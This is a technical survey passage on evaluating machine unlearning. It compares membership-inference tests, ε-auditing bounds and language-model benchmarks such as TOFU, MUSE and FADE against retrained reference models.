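Average accuracy also hides differences between images. Every method made some removed images easier to detect than before unlearning. After NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, U-LiRA also identified nearly 70% of the retained images as training images with more confidence than before. For SCRUB and the sparsity method, the share was over half. Hayes and colleagues think this is probably because these methods train further on the retain set and overfit to it. One person's deletion request can therefore make it easier to find out that other people's photographs are in the training set.

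Even a strong sample-specific test is unreliable for a single model. Hayes and colleagues unlearned one image 100 times, varying only the order of the batches. The two bell curves for this image were well separated, yet U-LiRA misclassified ten of the 100 models as never trained on it.

### Language models and overshooting

Running U-LiRA on a language model is feasible when the training to be undone is short. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 examples of instructions and answers plus 300 examples of their own: 100 random strings, 100 answers that revealed private information and 100 false or hostile answers. They removed one group of 100 at a time, using either gradient ascent on that group or further training on the remaining data. For each group, they used 20 models that had unlearned it and 20 that had never trained on it, and fitted the curves using half of each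 set.

U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher for the private and the false answers. For the random strings, it dropped sharply after two passes of further training, then climbed back to its original level by the tenth. After two passes, the model's loss on the strings was about the same as if it had never seen them. The loss then kept rising until the strings stood out because the model predicted them unusually badly.

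It is hard to stop unlearning at the right moment. The researchers tried dropping each string from unlearning once its loss reached the average for models that had never seen it. The loss on many dropped strings rose afterward, probably because the model was learning to assign a high loss to any random string. U-LiRA still correctly told removed strings from unseen ones over 75% of the time.

U-LiRA can also miss differences because it assumes that margins follow a bell curve. In an artificial example where the margins after unlearning had two peaks, its accuracy was about 58%, while a test that fitted more flexible curves reached nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 image, the accuracies were 50.1% and 55.6%. An accuracy near 50% may therefore mean only that the test cannot detect the kind of difference present.

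### A model that only guesses

Georgiev and colleagues point out that a method can also pass U-LiRA by reducing the model to random guessing. If a CIFAR-10 classifier assigns every class a probability of 10% for every image, removed and unseen images have identical margins and no test can tell them apart.

The objection depends on how the evaluator fits the curve for images the model never saw. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Hayes and colleagues fitted it to models that had unlearned *other* images. If the method ruins every model, the evaluator is comparing ruined models with each other and finds no difference. In their general description of U-LiRA, and in the PaLM 2 experiment, the curve comes from models that were trained without the sample and never went through unlearning. A ruined model would stand out from those, as the overshot random strings did.

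KLoM avoids the problem by always comparing margins with an explicit reference. Georgiev and colleagues think this reference can be any useful model that does not depend on the forget set, including one trained with a different algorithm or an ensemble of several models, and not just an ordinary retrained model. A simpler safeguard is to report the model's accuracy alongside the test, and Hayes and colleagues list accuracy as a separate requirement. This would reveal a total collapse, but a moderate loss of quality may still hide part of what the test is meant to detect.

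### A score that retraining always passes

Membership tests make mistakes, so retraining does not always get the best score. For example, the forget set may by chance contain more blurry photographs than the unseen set. If a crude test labels every blurry photograph "removed", it will appear to find traces of the forget set even in a retrained model.

Tu and colleagues designed a version of the game in which such accidents cancel out. They split the data into a retain set, a forget set and an unseen set of the same size as the forget set, and define the adversary's *advantage* as

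| average over all splits of ( Pr[guess "removed", for a removed sample] − Pr[guess "removed", for an unseen sample] ) |

The *unlearning quality* is 1 minus the advantage of the best possible adversary. This advantage is an average over every possible split, so each photograph is in the forget set as often as in the unseen set.

Training a model for every split is infeasible, but two splits are enough to keep this symmetry. Suppose 60% of the removed and 40% of the unseen photographs are blurry. Against a retrained model, the crude test gives a difference of 0.2. When the evaluator swaps the two sets' roles and repeats the whole procedure, the difference is −0.2, so the average is zero. Tu and colleagues prove that this *SWAP test* gives retraining an advantage of exactly zero, whatever adversary the evaluator uses. Two randomly chosen splits lack this guarantee, and Tu and colleagues construct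 an adversary that reaches the maximum advantage of 1 on such splits, even against retraining.

On CIFAR-10, the new score and an ordinary membership test give very different rankings. The membership test reports AUC, the probability that it ranks a random removed sample above a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows 1 − AUC, so higher values are meant to indicate better unlearning.

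| Method | Unlearning quality | 1 − AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.587 | 0.380 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.628 | 0.299 |
| Fisher forgetting (adds noise to weights) | 0.709 | 0.325 |
| SSD (dampens weights important to the forget set) | 0.888 | 0.244 |
| Retraining | 0.993 | 0.488 |

All of these approximate methods are worse than doing nothing when judged by AUC, and SSD is the worst, but SSD is the best of them when judged by unlearning quality. Tu and colleagues find the second ranking more plausible because SSD was the most recent method they tested, which is a weak argument. Their better argument is that unlearning quality ranked the methods consistently across datasets of different sizes and kinds.

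They also connect the score to certificates. If a method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning, no adversary's advantage can exceed

2 · ( 1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) )

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.12. With δ = 0, it passes 1 at an ε of about 1.1, and beyond that it excludes nothing. An experiment tested the theorem on models trained with differential privacy, which guarantees (ε, δ)-unlearning even if the developer does nothing. As expected, the quality of "no unlearning" fell as the guarantee weakened, from 0.972 at ε = 50 to 0.587 with no privacy. But the limit excludes nothing even at ε = 50, so the experiment confirms only the direction of the relationship.

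A score of 0.587 is also surprisingly high for a model that has unlearned nothing, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to weak tests. They used the strongest of several existing adversaries to approximate the best possible one, and left out a method that trains a separate test for every removed sample because it takes too long. Given the results for U-LiRA, their scores probably overstate the protection. The symmetry does not answer the random-guessing objection either, since a model that treats all images alike gives every adversary an advantage of zero.

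### From correct guesses to a lower bound on ε

Sarmasarkar and colleagues use membership tests to check certificates. Their auditor computes ε_LB, a high-probability lower bound on the method's true ε.

Consider two batches of images, A and B. The auditor tosses a coin to decide which batch goes into the training set, trains the model and unlearns that batch. The other batch is never used. The auditor then looks at the unlearned model's outputs and guesses which batch it was. If the method achieves (ε, 0)-unlearning, a model that unlearned A and a model that unlearned B both have nearly the same distribution as a model that saw neither. Any outcome's probability differs by a factor of at most e^ε between each of them and that reference, hence by at most e^(2ε) between the two. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

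e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 1)

For ε = 0.5, an auditor can be right at most 73% of the time. An auditor who is reliably right 95% of the time has shown that ε is at least 1.47. The method doesn't need a retrained model, because it compares unlearned models that had different forget sets.

With only two batches, even an auditor who is always right gets a small bound. To get a larger one, the auditor uses thousands of batches, puts a random half of them into the forget set and guesses only where the evidence is clearest. On CIFAR-100, each batch was a single image, and the auditor guessed on 3,000 of 4,500 images per run. By the paper's formula, getting about two thirds of these guesses right is enough for a bound of around 80. Such values combine evidence from thousands of images and describe the whole forget set, so they are not comparable with the competition's ε for a single photograph.

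The uncertified methods produced these bounds, at 95% confidence:

| Method | CIFAR-100, random forget set | CIFAR-100, forget set mostly from separate classes | Shakespeare text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |

The Hessian-based method comes with a certificate, but the certificate's proof requires a convex loss. The audit shows what can happen when someone applies the method to a neural network, whose loss is not convex. The audit would refute a claim of, say, ε = 1 for any method with a bound of 80. Strictly, it refutes only claims with δ = 0, because the step from ε to 2ε does not carry over well to positive δ.

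The bounds were very small for the two methods with certificates for non-convex losses. For the noisy fine-tuning method of Koloskova and colleagues, they were close to zero even with settings that guarantee only ε = 100,000. These results are consistent with the certificates but do not strongly support them. The auditor used just six large batches and 100 runs for the fine-tuning method, and by the paper's formula, perfect guesses in every run would have given a bound of only about 3.2, far too low to contradict a guarantee of 100,000.

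The near-zero bound suggests that the method hides the forget set far better than its certificate guarantees, unless a better test would give a higher bound. Sarmasarkar and colleagues examined this on simple convex problems, where they could fit curves to the weights themselves. The gap was narrower but still wide, with a bound of 2.5 for a claimed ε of 10 on one problem and 2.3 for a claimed ε of 100 on another. For ascent on the forget set, the bound was 0.17 on Shakespeare but about 80 on CIFAR-100, so a low bound on one dataset is no reason to expect a low one on another.

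### Checking the test on a retrained model

All these tests assume that the unseen samples are a fair substitute for the removed ones. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested this assumption by running a membership test on models that had never trained on the removed samples. If the test finds a difference between the removed and unseen samples in these models, the test is flawed.

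They used two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two collections of text that researchers often use for membership tests. ArxivMIA contains abstracts of scientific papers, and BookMIA contains excerpts from books. For each combination of model and collection, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 texts to get the original model, and fine-tuned the same starting model on 800 of those texts to get the retrained model. The other 200 texts were the forget set. The membership score of a text was its loss divided by its loss before fine-tuning. They computed the AUC for distinguishing the 200 removed texts from 300 unseen ones, which should be about 0.5 for a retrained model.

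| Collection | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

The ArxivMIA results are close to 0.5, but an AUC of 0.122 means the score ranks removed and unseen texts in the same order in 88% of pairs. An evaluator who trusted this test would conclude that retraining had failed to remove the texts.

The explanation seems to lie in BookMIA's labels, which mark whether an excerpt was probably in language models' pre-training data, not whether it was used in fine-tuning. Gulati and Wunder had drawn the forget and retain sets from the "present" group and the unseen texts from the "absent" group, which contains different books. Fine-tuning on 800 excerpts from the "present" group plausibly made the model better at other excerpts from that group, including the 200 left out of fine-tuning. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the unseen texts with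 unused ones from the same group, the AUC for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They tried this only after seeing the problem and only for that one combination. Before fine-tuning, the AUC on BookMIA had been 0.460, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, so testing the starting model would not have revealed the mismatch.

Tu and colleagues' game would avoid this error because it draws the forget set and the unseen set at random from the same pool. But real deletion requests are not random, and unseen samples that resemble the removed ones can be hard to find.

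Gulati and Wunder conclude that evaluators should use a membership test only if its average AUC for retrained models lies between 0.45 and 0.55. An unlearned model must then meet four criteria at once:

- **Membership:** its own AUC is strictly between 0.45 and 0.55.
- **Targeted shift:** its loss on the forget set moves at least half as far as retraining moves it, while its loss on the retain set moves by no more than a fifth of that distance.
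- **Utility:** its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises by at most 10% on both retained and held-out texts.
- **Valid run:** the loss never becomes infinite or undefined during unlearning, and never exceeds 20 on any batch.

For example, suppose retraining raises the loss on the forget set from 2.0 to 2.4. An unlearned model with a loss of 2.3 on that set has achieved 75% of the increase, which is enough. But the model fails if its loss on the retain set also rises by 0.1, which is 25% of the same increase.

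Some movement in the loss on the forget set is normal for a model in use, even when nobody deletes anything. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed moved the loss by less than 1% of the retraining distance on average. A routine update with 200 new texts moved it by 13% on ArxivMIA and 6% on BookMIA. These shifts are much smaller than the required half.

They applied the four criteria to three approximate methods on ArxivMIA with the Llama model, using three random seeds. The methods were gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, negative preference optimization (a gentler form of ascent) combined with the same training, and SCRUB. Retraining met all four criteria for every seed, but none of the settings they tried for the approximate methods met all four for any seed.

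The membership criterion alone would have been badly misleading. At four of its seven strengths, gradient ascent produced an average AUC in the accepted range but multiplied the perplexity on retained texts by between 13 and 49 million. On BookMIA with the corrected comparison, a severely damaged model scored 0.501, closer to the ideal than the retrained model's 0.523. These results illustrate the random-guessing objection. Averaging over seeds was also misleading, because at one setting the averages met the targeted-shift and utility criteria but only one of the three models met both.

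The experiment does not show that the three methods fail in general, because the thresholds are engineering choices and the models were small and updated only through low-rank adapters, a small set of added weights. The check on retrained models is more widely useful because it needs only a few retraining runs and can expose a faulty test before anyone relies on it.

### Real deletions that a test misses

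A test can also miss a real deletion. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, looked for such cases with 502 retrained models on two image collections, one of aircraft and one of cats and dogs. They removed one photograph at a time and retrained without it, so every deletion was real. The evaluator then had to detect when a model had never trained on the photograph, while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the models that had.

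The test missed many deletions. It started with the part of the network's internal readings that the classifier uses, which has 36 dimensions for the 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The researchers then widened it step by step to all 512 dimensions of the last internal layer. For 7.8% of the photographs, the test detected the deletion only with these wider readings. One was a picture of an English cocker spaniel, whose deletion the test first detected at 256 dimensions, though from 384 dimensions upwards the spaniel's test exceeded the limit on false alarms. The test did not detect the deletion of an American bulldog's picture at any width.

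The 7.8% figure is rough because each photograph had only one retrained model, and a test that allows up to 5% false alarms at each of ten widths will sometimes flag a model by chance. If a photograph's memorisation score is near zero, deleting it may leave nothing to detect, so not every missed deletion is an error in the test. Still, the experiment shows that an evaluator who sees no change after unlearning cannot conclude that the unlearning failed.

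Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any fixed set of readings can reveal. Imagine one alarm for each of n training samples, which should respond strongly when someone deletes that sample and weakly when someone deletes another. Each alarm is a weighted sum of the same d readings. If the alarms must stay completely silent for other deletions, d has to be at least n, because n independent signals do not fit into fewer than n numbers. If an alarm may respond to other deletions with up to a fraction ρ of its proper strength, the requirement relaxes to

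d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

For 256 samples and ρ = 0.1, a test needs at least 73 readings. With only 30, some alarm must respond to a wrong deletion with at least 17% of its proper strength. For a fixed ρ below one half, the necessary number grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of n, so no fixed number of readings suffices for ever larger training sets. The result applies only to weighted sums, and an evaluator can add readings by querying the model with more inputs, so it limits small tests but does not rule out testing outputs.

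In an artificial example, Luo and colleagues trained a small model to generate pairs of one of 16 colours and one of 16 shapes, with each of the 256 pairs appearing once in the training data. They retrained it without one pair at a time and drew 1,020 outputs per test. An evaluator who counted colours and shapes separately could not reliably identify any of the deleted pairs. Leaving out the red circle, for instance, makes both red and circles slightly rarer, but so does leaving out other red shapes and other circles. An evaluator who counted pairs in the same outputs identified all 256 deletions, because those counts preserved which colour appeared with which shape.

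When a forget set contains several samples, a method may remove only some of them. Suppose a request covers samples 1 and 2. An alarm that responds only to the deletion of sample 1 will correctly stay silent when someone deletes 3 and 4, but it will wrongly sound when someone deletes 1 and 3. In a version of the task with 16 pairs, Luo and colleagues calculated the best possible alarm for each of the 120 two-sample requests. The strongest false response was 14% of the proper one when they compared each request only with deletions that shared no sample with it, and 43% when they included partial deletions. An evaluator who never tests partial deletions may therefore mistake partial unlearning for complete unlearning.

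The researchers also used the colour and shape task to test unlearning methods on every possible single deletion. A method covers a pair if the pair-counting evaluator detects its deletion at least 90% of the time and raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time under any other deletion. Retraining covered every pair. The best approximate method covered 98% of pairs when there were 16, 29% when there were 64 and 17% when there were 256. Gradient ascent covered none, because it suppressed so many other pairs along with the requested one that the evaluator raised false alarms for every pair. With 800 update steps instead of 80, five of 28 configurations covered all 256 pairs, but training this model from scratch also takes 800 steps.

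## Language models compared with a retrained reference

A classifier chooses from a short list of classes, so an evaluator can compare two models' probabilities for the correct class. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Asked what an author's father did for a living, it might write "He was a dermatologist", "Her father treated skin diseases" or "I don't know". The evaluator has to decide which of the many possible answers to compare.

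Unlearning may also affect some wordings of a question more than others. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared different kinds of paraphrases of the same English questions after unlearning. Paraphrases that changed a modal verb gave the correct answer a higher likelihood than other kinds in 68% of comparisons, while those that changed the word order did so in 42%. In *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026), facts that had become inaccessible in one language persisted in held-out languages. This happened with each of the eight languages used as the starting point.

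Retraining a large language model from scratch is rarely affordable. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), most studies therefore fine-tune a pre-trained model on a small, controlled dataset and then unlearn part of it. The retrained reference is the same pre-trained model fine-tuned only on the retain set. These results may not apply to unlearning pre-training data, especially since the effect of unlearning can depend on the order of the training stages.

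Many evaluations don't use a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues describe the usual scores, which measure how closely the model's answer resembles the true one in wording or meaning, and how much probability the model assigns to the true answer. Low scores count as successful unlearning.

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one is informative only if retraining without the forget set changes the model's outputs. Wichert and Sikdar (2024), in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, found that when the forget set is chosen at random, the unlearned model usually resembles the original, so a good score may mean that the method did nothing. When they removed influential samples instead, the unlearned models deviated significantly from the retrained ones.

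### TOFU and the truth ratio

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented the facts in *TOFU* to make sure that retraining without some of them would change the model. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. They specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance, because GPT-4 on its own kept producing authors born in the 1970s. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

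The probability of the true answer is a poor basis for comparison, because two retrained models with different seeds may assign it different probabilities. The exact wording used in training may also have an inflated probability. Maini and colleagues instead compare a paraphrase of the true answer with five wrong answers in the same style:

R = [ average over wrong answers a′ of P(a′ | question)^(1/length of a′) ] / P(paraphrased true answer | question)^(1/length)

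Lengths are in tokens, and the exponent keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. R is called the *truth ratio*. For example, one question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in, where the true answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. If a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.60 per token and the wrong ones 0.33 on average, R is 0.55. A model that was not trained on text about her might give 0.40 and 0.36, so R is 0.9. These ratios are typical. In *Nullify* (2026), the original model's ratios peak near 0.57 and the retrained model's centre on about 0.9.

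The evaluator computes R for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model, and compares the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F_u(x) be the share of questions for which the unlearned model's ratio is at most x, and F_r(x) the same share for the retrained model. The test uses the largest gap between these two curves:

D = max over x of |F_u(x) − F_r(x)|

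The p-value is the probability that two samples from the same distribution would show a gap of at least D. For n questions per model, the formulas in the paper's appendix reduce to p ≈ 2·exp(−n·D²). Maini and colleagues call this p-value the *forget quality* and use the conventional threshold of 0.05.

### What the p-value can and cannot mean

A low p-value is evidence that the two models' truth ratios differ. A high one means only that the test found no clear difference, which may be because it had few questions. If D is 0.2, for example, p is about 0.40 with 40 questions, and the method passes comfortably, but p falls to about 0.0000002 with 400 questions, although the gap is the same size. The same effect appears in Maini and colleagues' comparisons, where the original Llama model, which had unlearned nothing, scored 0.0005 on the smallest forget set and 10⁻¹⁹ on the largest. *Inference-Time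 Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) therefore describes forget quality as a measure of how detectable a difference is, not how large it is, and reports that every method it tested did worse on 200 questions than on 40.

Forget quality is a p-value, so it cannot measure confidence that the two distributions are the same, although Maini and colleagues describe it that way. If two independent samples come from the same distribution, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.9 is no better than 0.6. In TOFU the samples are not independent, since both models answer the same questions, which tends to raise the p-value. Llama models retrained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data had p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 when compared with one another on forgotten questions.

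The test also pools all the questions. If the unlearned model has a ratio of 0.5 on one question and 1.1 on another, and the retrained model has the reverse, the pooled ratios are identical and D is zero. So an unlearned model could retain a lot of information about one author and still pass, if it errs in the opposite direction on another.

A low p-value also does not show that knowledge remains. The pre-trained Llama model, which had never seen any of the invented authors, scored 0.0031 against the model retrained on 90% of the data. Maini and colleagues count this comparison as a success, but the model fails by their own threshold. This is probably because the retrained model had learned the style of the answers from the other 180 authors, while the pre-trained model had not. The score therefore depends on matching everything the retrained model learned from the retain set, as the retrained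 standard requires.

Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish can pass the test, because it may assign similarly low probabilities to true and false answers. They therefore report forget quality together with *model utility*, which combines nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general knowledge. A network with random weights failed the test on 400 questions, with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁹, so a model producing gibberish passes only if its ratios happen to be distributed like the retrained model's.

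None of the four unlearning methods tested gave a satisfactory result. With a forget set of 40 questions, no method reached a p-value of 0.05, even when an extended run made ten passes over the set. With larger forget sets, some models reached high p-values, but those models had become unusable.

Each comparison uses one unlearned and one retrained model. Maini and colleagues considered using over 500 models of each kind, as the 2023 competition did, but ruled this out as too expensive for language models. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) compromises by training additional original models for TOFU with the same recipe as the published one.

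### MUSE and privacy leakage

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text instead of invented authors. One collection contains BBC news articles from after August 2023, and the other contains the Harry Potter books. For each collection, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model whose pre-training had not included the texts. The benchmark has six criteria, including whether unlearning still works for large forget sets and for several requests in a row. Two scores use word overlap to measure memorisation, one when the model continues a passage from the forget set and the other when it answers questions about the set.

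The privacy score uses a membership test, Min-K% Prob, which looks at the least probable tokens of a text. As before, AUC measures how well the test separates removed texts from unseen ones:

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

The ideal PrivLeak score is zero. A negative score means that the model still assigns too high a probability to the removed texts, and a positive score means that it assigns too low a probability. On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47. The original model's AUC was close to 0, because it assigned nearly all the training texts a higher probability than unseen ones, so its PrivLeak was about −100%.

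| Model (news articles) | Continues forgotten text | Answers on forget set | PrivLeak (%) | Answers on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) with a penalty for changes on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

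The retrained model scores well above zero on both memorisation measures because it can correctly predict some answers and common phrases. Lee and colleagues describe methods that push these scores down to zero as performing exceptionally well, but compared with retraining, these methods push the scores too low. No single column of the table reveals both of the problems found with gradient ascent. On its own, gradient ascent had the best PrivLeak in the table but lost every ability that the benchmark measures. When combined with training on the retain set, it came within about two points of the retrained model's answer score, but it made the removed articles so improbable that the membership test could easily identify them.

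Dividing by the retrained AUC makes PrivLeak hard to compare across datasets. A difference of 0.05 counts as 11% if the retrained AUC is 0.47, but as 41% if it is 0.122. The retrained AUC was 0.122 in one of the tests that Gulati and Wunder showed to be faulty by checking them on retrained models. Papers such as *GROM* (2026) still use PrivLeak. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) avoids the division by scoring each of four membership tests as 1 minus the absolute difference between the two AUCs. But if the AUC is 1 for the original model and 0.5 for the retrained one, the original model scores 0.5 without any unlearning.

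### How the scores held up

By 2025 there were dozens of such scores and no agreement on which to trust. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of them on models whose training data was known. They trained 30 small Llama models on the facts in TOFU's largest forget set, in forms such as biographies and reworded questions, and another 30 on similar data without these facts. A score's *faithfulness* is its AUC in separating the two groups.

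They also measured whether a score gave the same result on about 400 unlearned models after later changes to the models. One change rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory that adds no information about the forget set. The other was a relearning test. In the table, 1 is the best possible value.

| Score | Faithfulness | Stability under rounding | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
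| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Membership test using the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Extraction strength (how readily the model completes an answer word for word) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Word overlap with the true answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The truth ratio was the most faithful of the twelve scores, which supports Maini and colleagues' choice. However, the 30 models that knew the facts had learned them in the ordinary way and had not undergone unlearning. A score can detect knowledge in such models and still miss knowledge that unlearning has made harder to elicit. The poor results for membership tests under rounding suggest that this happens, because after some unlearning methods, rounding the weights made the removed texts detectable again. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since extended the same kind of tests to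 models that also process images.

Dorna and colleagues then ranked eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of three scores, for memorisation, privacy and utility. The best method, SimNPO, scored 0.53, and the retrained model scored only 0.58. The retrained model's memorisation score was 0.31, because the score is higher for models that show less knowledge of the forgotten data, and a retrained model can still guess some of it correctly. A method with scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 would have a mean of 0.77 and outrank retraining, even though it would differ from the retrained model in having a higher memorisation score and a lower privacy score. The privacy score does penalise extreme cases. A method combining gradient ascent with training on the retain set scored 0.97 for memorisation but 0.003 for privacy. Dorna and colleagues also found that other ways of combining the scores produced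 very different rankings.

### FADE

All the scores so far depend on texts the evaluator chose in advance. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show how much this choice can matter. They used gradient ascent to unlearn TOFU's smallest forget set from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The logarithm of the forget quality appeared to improve from −20.73 to −5.03 when measured with TOFU's paraphrased answers, but it was −31.05 with the original answers. (The paper calls these base-10 logarithms, but with 40 questions the p-value cannot fall below about 10⁻²³, so they may be natural ones.) The model still recited some of the original answers word for word, for example that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. It would have failed the 0.05 threshold with either set of answers, so the improvement was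 misleading but did not produce a false pass.

Cho and colleagues propose to let the models supply the answers. For each question, they draw 100 answers from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned model, and compute how probable each model finds both sets. With r(x) and u(x) as the probabilities that the retrained and the unlearned model give to answer x, their measure is

FADE = E[ log(r(x)/u(x)), with x drawn from the retrained model ] + E[ log(u(x)/r(x)), with x drawn from the unlearned model ]

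where E stands for the average. This is the KL divergence in both directions, added together. Suppose only two answers are possible. The retrained model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the unlearned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The two terms are 0.51 and 0.37, so FADE is 0.88. It is zero only if both models give every answer the same probability.

Even two retrained models don't have a FADE of zero between them, because training is random, so Cho and colleagues used the FADE between models retrained with three different seeds as a baseline. None of the five unlearning methods they tested on TOFU came close to it. Inverted hinge loss had nearly the best possible forget quality and good utility on the largest forget set, but still ended far from the baseline. Gradient ascent moved further from the retrained model the longer it ran.

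A question about the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of the invented authors, shows why. The table gives the *negative log-likelihood* of several answers, which is minus the natural logarithm of each answer's probability, measured in nats. An answer at 1 nat has a probability of 37%, and each further nat divides the probability by about 2.72.

| Answer | Three retrained models | Gradient ascent | NPO | DPO (preference training) |
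|---|---|---|---|---|
| a respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9, 0.9, 1.7 | 2,112 | 29.9 | 20.6 |
| a professional photographer | 3.7, 4.3, 3.5 | 1,744 | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| an accountant | 4.1, 4.2, 6.8 | 1,608 | 25.2 | 13.8 |

The retrained models were trained without the answer, but their guesses are similar. Each assigns a probability between 15% and 41% to the answer naming the dermatologist in Taipei. After DPO, the probability of that answer is about one in 900 million. The model instead assigns more probability to replies such as "My understanding doesn't cover that subject", which the retrained model almost never produces (a negative log-probability of 72 nats). After gradient ascent, the model repeats a single word.

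A large FADE value shows that a model's outputs differ from the retrained model's, but not in which direction. Much of the difference here arises because these models no longer make ordinary guesses, so they have not necessarily kept what they should have forgotten. They still fail by the retrained standard, and the missing guesses may reveal which authors were in the forget set, but someone who only wants the facts to be unavailable might accept this. FADE also has no upper limit, so a model that writes nonsense can have a much larger value than one that still produces the facts.

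FADE and forget quality can support opposite conclusions about a model that refuses to answer. The model in *Nullify* abstains when asked about the forgotten authors. Its forget quality is 0.96 on 200 questions and 0.58 on 400, and *Nullify* concludes that it is statistically indistinguishable from the retrained model. That conclusion holds, at most, for the models' truth ratios. If the *Nullify* model refused a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father and the retrained model guessed, as Cho and colleagues' retrained models do, anyone could tell the two apart from their answers.

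The same pattern appeared with image generators. Two methods for unlearning the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh achieved 98% to 100% on the usual score, the share of images that a classifier no longer assigns to the style. Their FADE values were between 176 and 342, compared with 84 to 108 before unlearning and less than 2 between retrained models. When prompted for a Van Gogh, a retrained model produces images in some other recognisable style, consistently across seeds, while these unlearned models produce images with no particular style. *TILDE* (2026) uses FADE for this kind of task.

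### Comparing a removed text with others

Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, connect likelihoods to the formal definition of unlearning. They worked with a translation model of 220 million parameters, small enough to train one version with the forget sets and one without. For a removed text x and n other texts r₁, …, r_n that neither model has seen, they compute

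g(x) = average over j of L(x) / (L(x) + L(rⱼ))

where L is the negative log-likelihood. If x is about as probable as the other texts, g is near 0.5, and if the model remembers x, g is smaller. *Generalized exposure* is the logarithm of the average g over retrained models minus the logarithm of the average g over unlearned ones. For example, if g is 0.5 for the retrained model and 0.25 for the unlearned one, the exposure is log 2, or 0.69. Its absolute value is a lower bound on ε in (ε, 0)-unlearning. The bound holds for averages over many training runs, whereas Baluta and colleagues had to estimate it from very few, so training randomness can produce a nonzero value by itself.

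With this measure, they found that gradient ascent could remove random strings with almost no loss of translation quality. Removing ordinary sentence pairs quickly lowered that quality, although a model never trained on those few pairs would have translated as well as the original. They also offer a version of the measure that replaces the retrained model with the original model's losses on unseen texts similar to x.

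### Trained wordings and held-out probes

An evaluator who has a retrained model must still choose which questions to ask. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (July 2026) tested what happens when the evaluator uses only wordings from training or unlearning. The alternative is a *held-out probe*, a prompt about the same fact in new words. If training used "Velk Tarrow was born in Ostrin", a held-out probe might be "The birthplace of Velk Tarrow is …". *SAUL* (2026) similarly reserves reworded TOFU questions for evaluation.

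Yang and Yeung taught each model eight invented facts, each in three wordings, mixed with ordinary encyclopedia text. The unlearning methods had to remove four of the facts and keep the other four. The retrained reference went through the same training stream without the four facts to be forgotten. Keeping four facts makes the task hard, because otherwise a method could simply restore the model from before the training. Yang and Yeung used nine models from five families (Qwen, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo), with between 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and ran each with five seeds, giving 45 combinations that they call cells. In each cell they applied four or five unlearning methods at four settings each, producing 820 candidate models in total.

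The usual criterion is the KL divergence between a candidate's predictions and those of the reference on the trained wordings. Candidates that met this criterion had an average loss on held-out probes 2.82 nats below the level for facts that a model never learned (95% interval 2.48 to 3.16). A lower loss means a higher probability, so they gave the correct answers about 17 times (e^2.82) the probability that a model without the facts would, for example 1.7% instead of 0.1%. They might not state a fact when asked, but they clearly retain some of it. The paper does not specify whether it averages the loss over tokens. If it does, the factor of 17 applies to each token, and a three-token answer would be about 4,700 times as probable.

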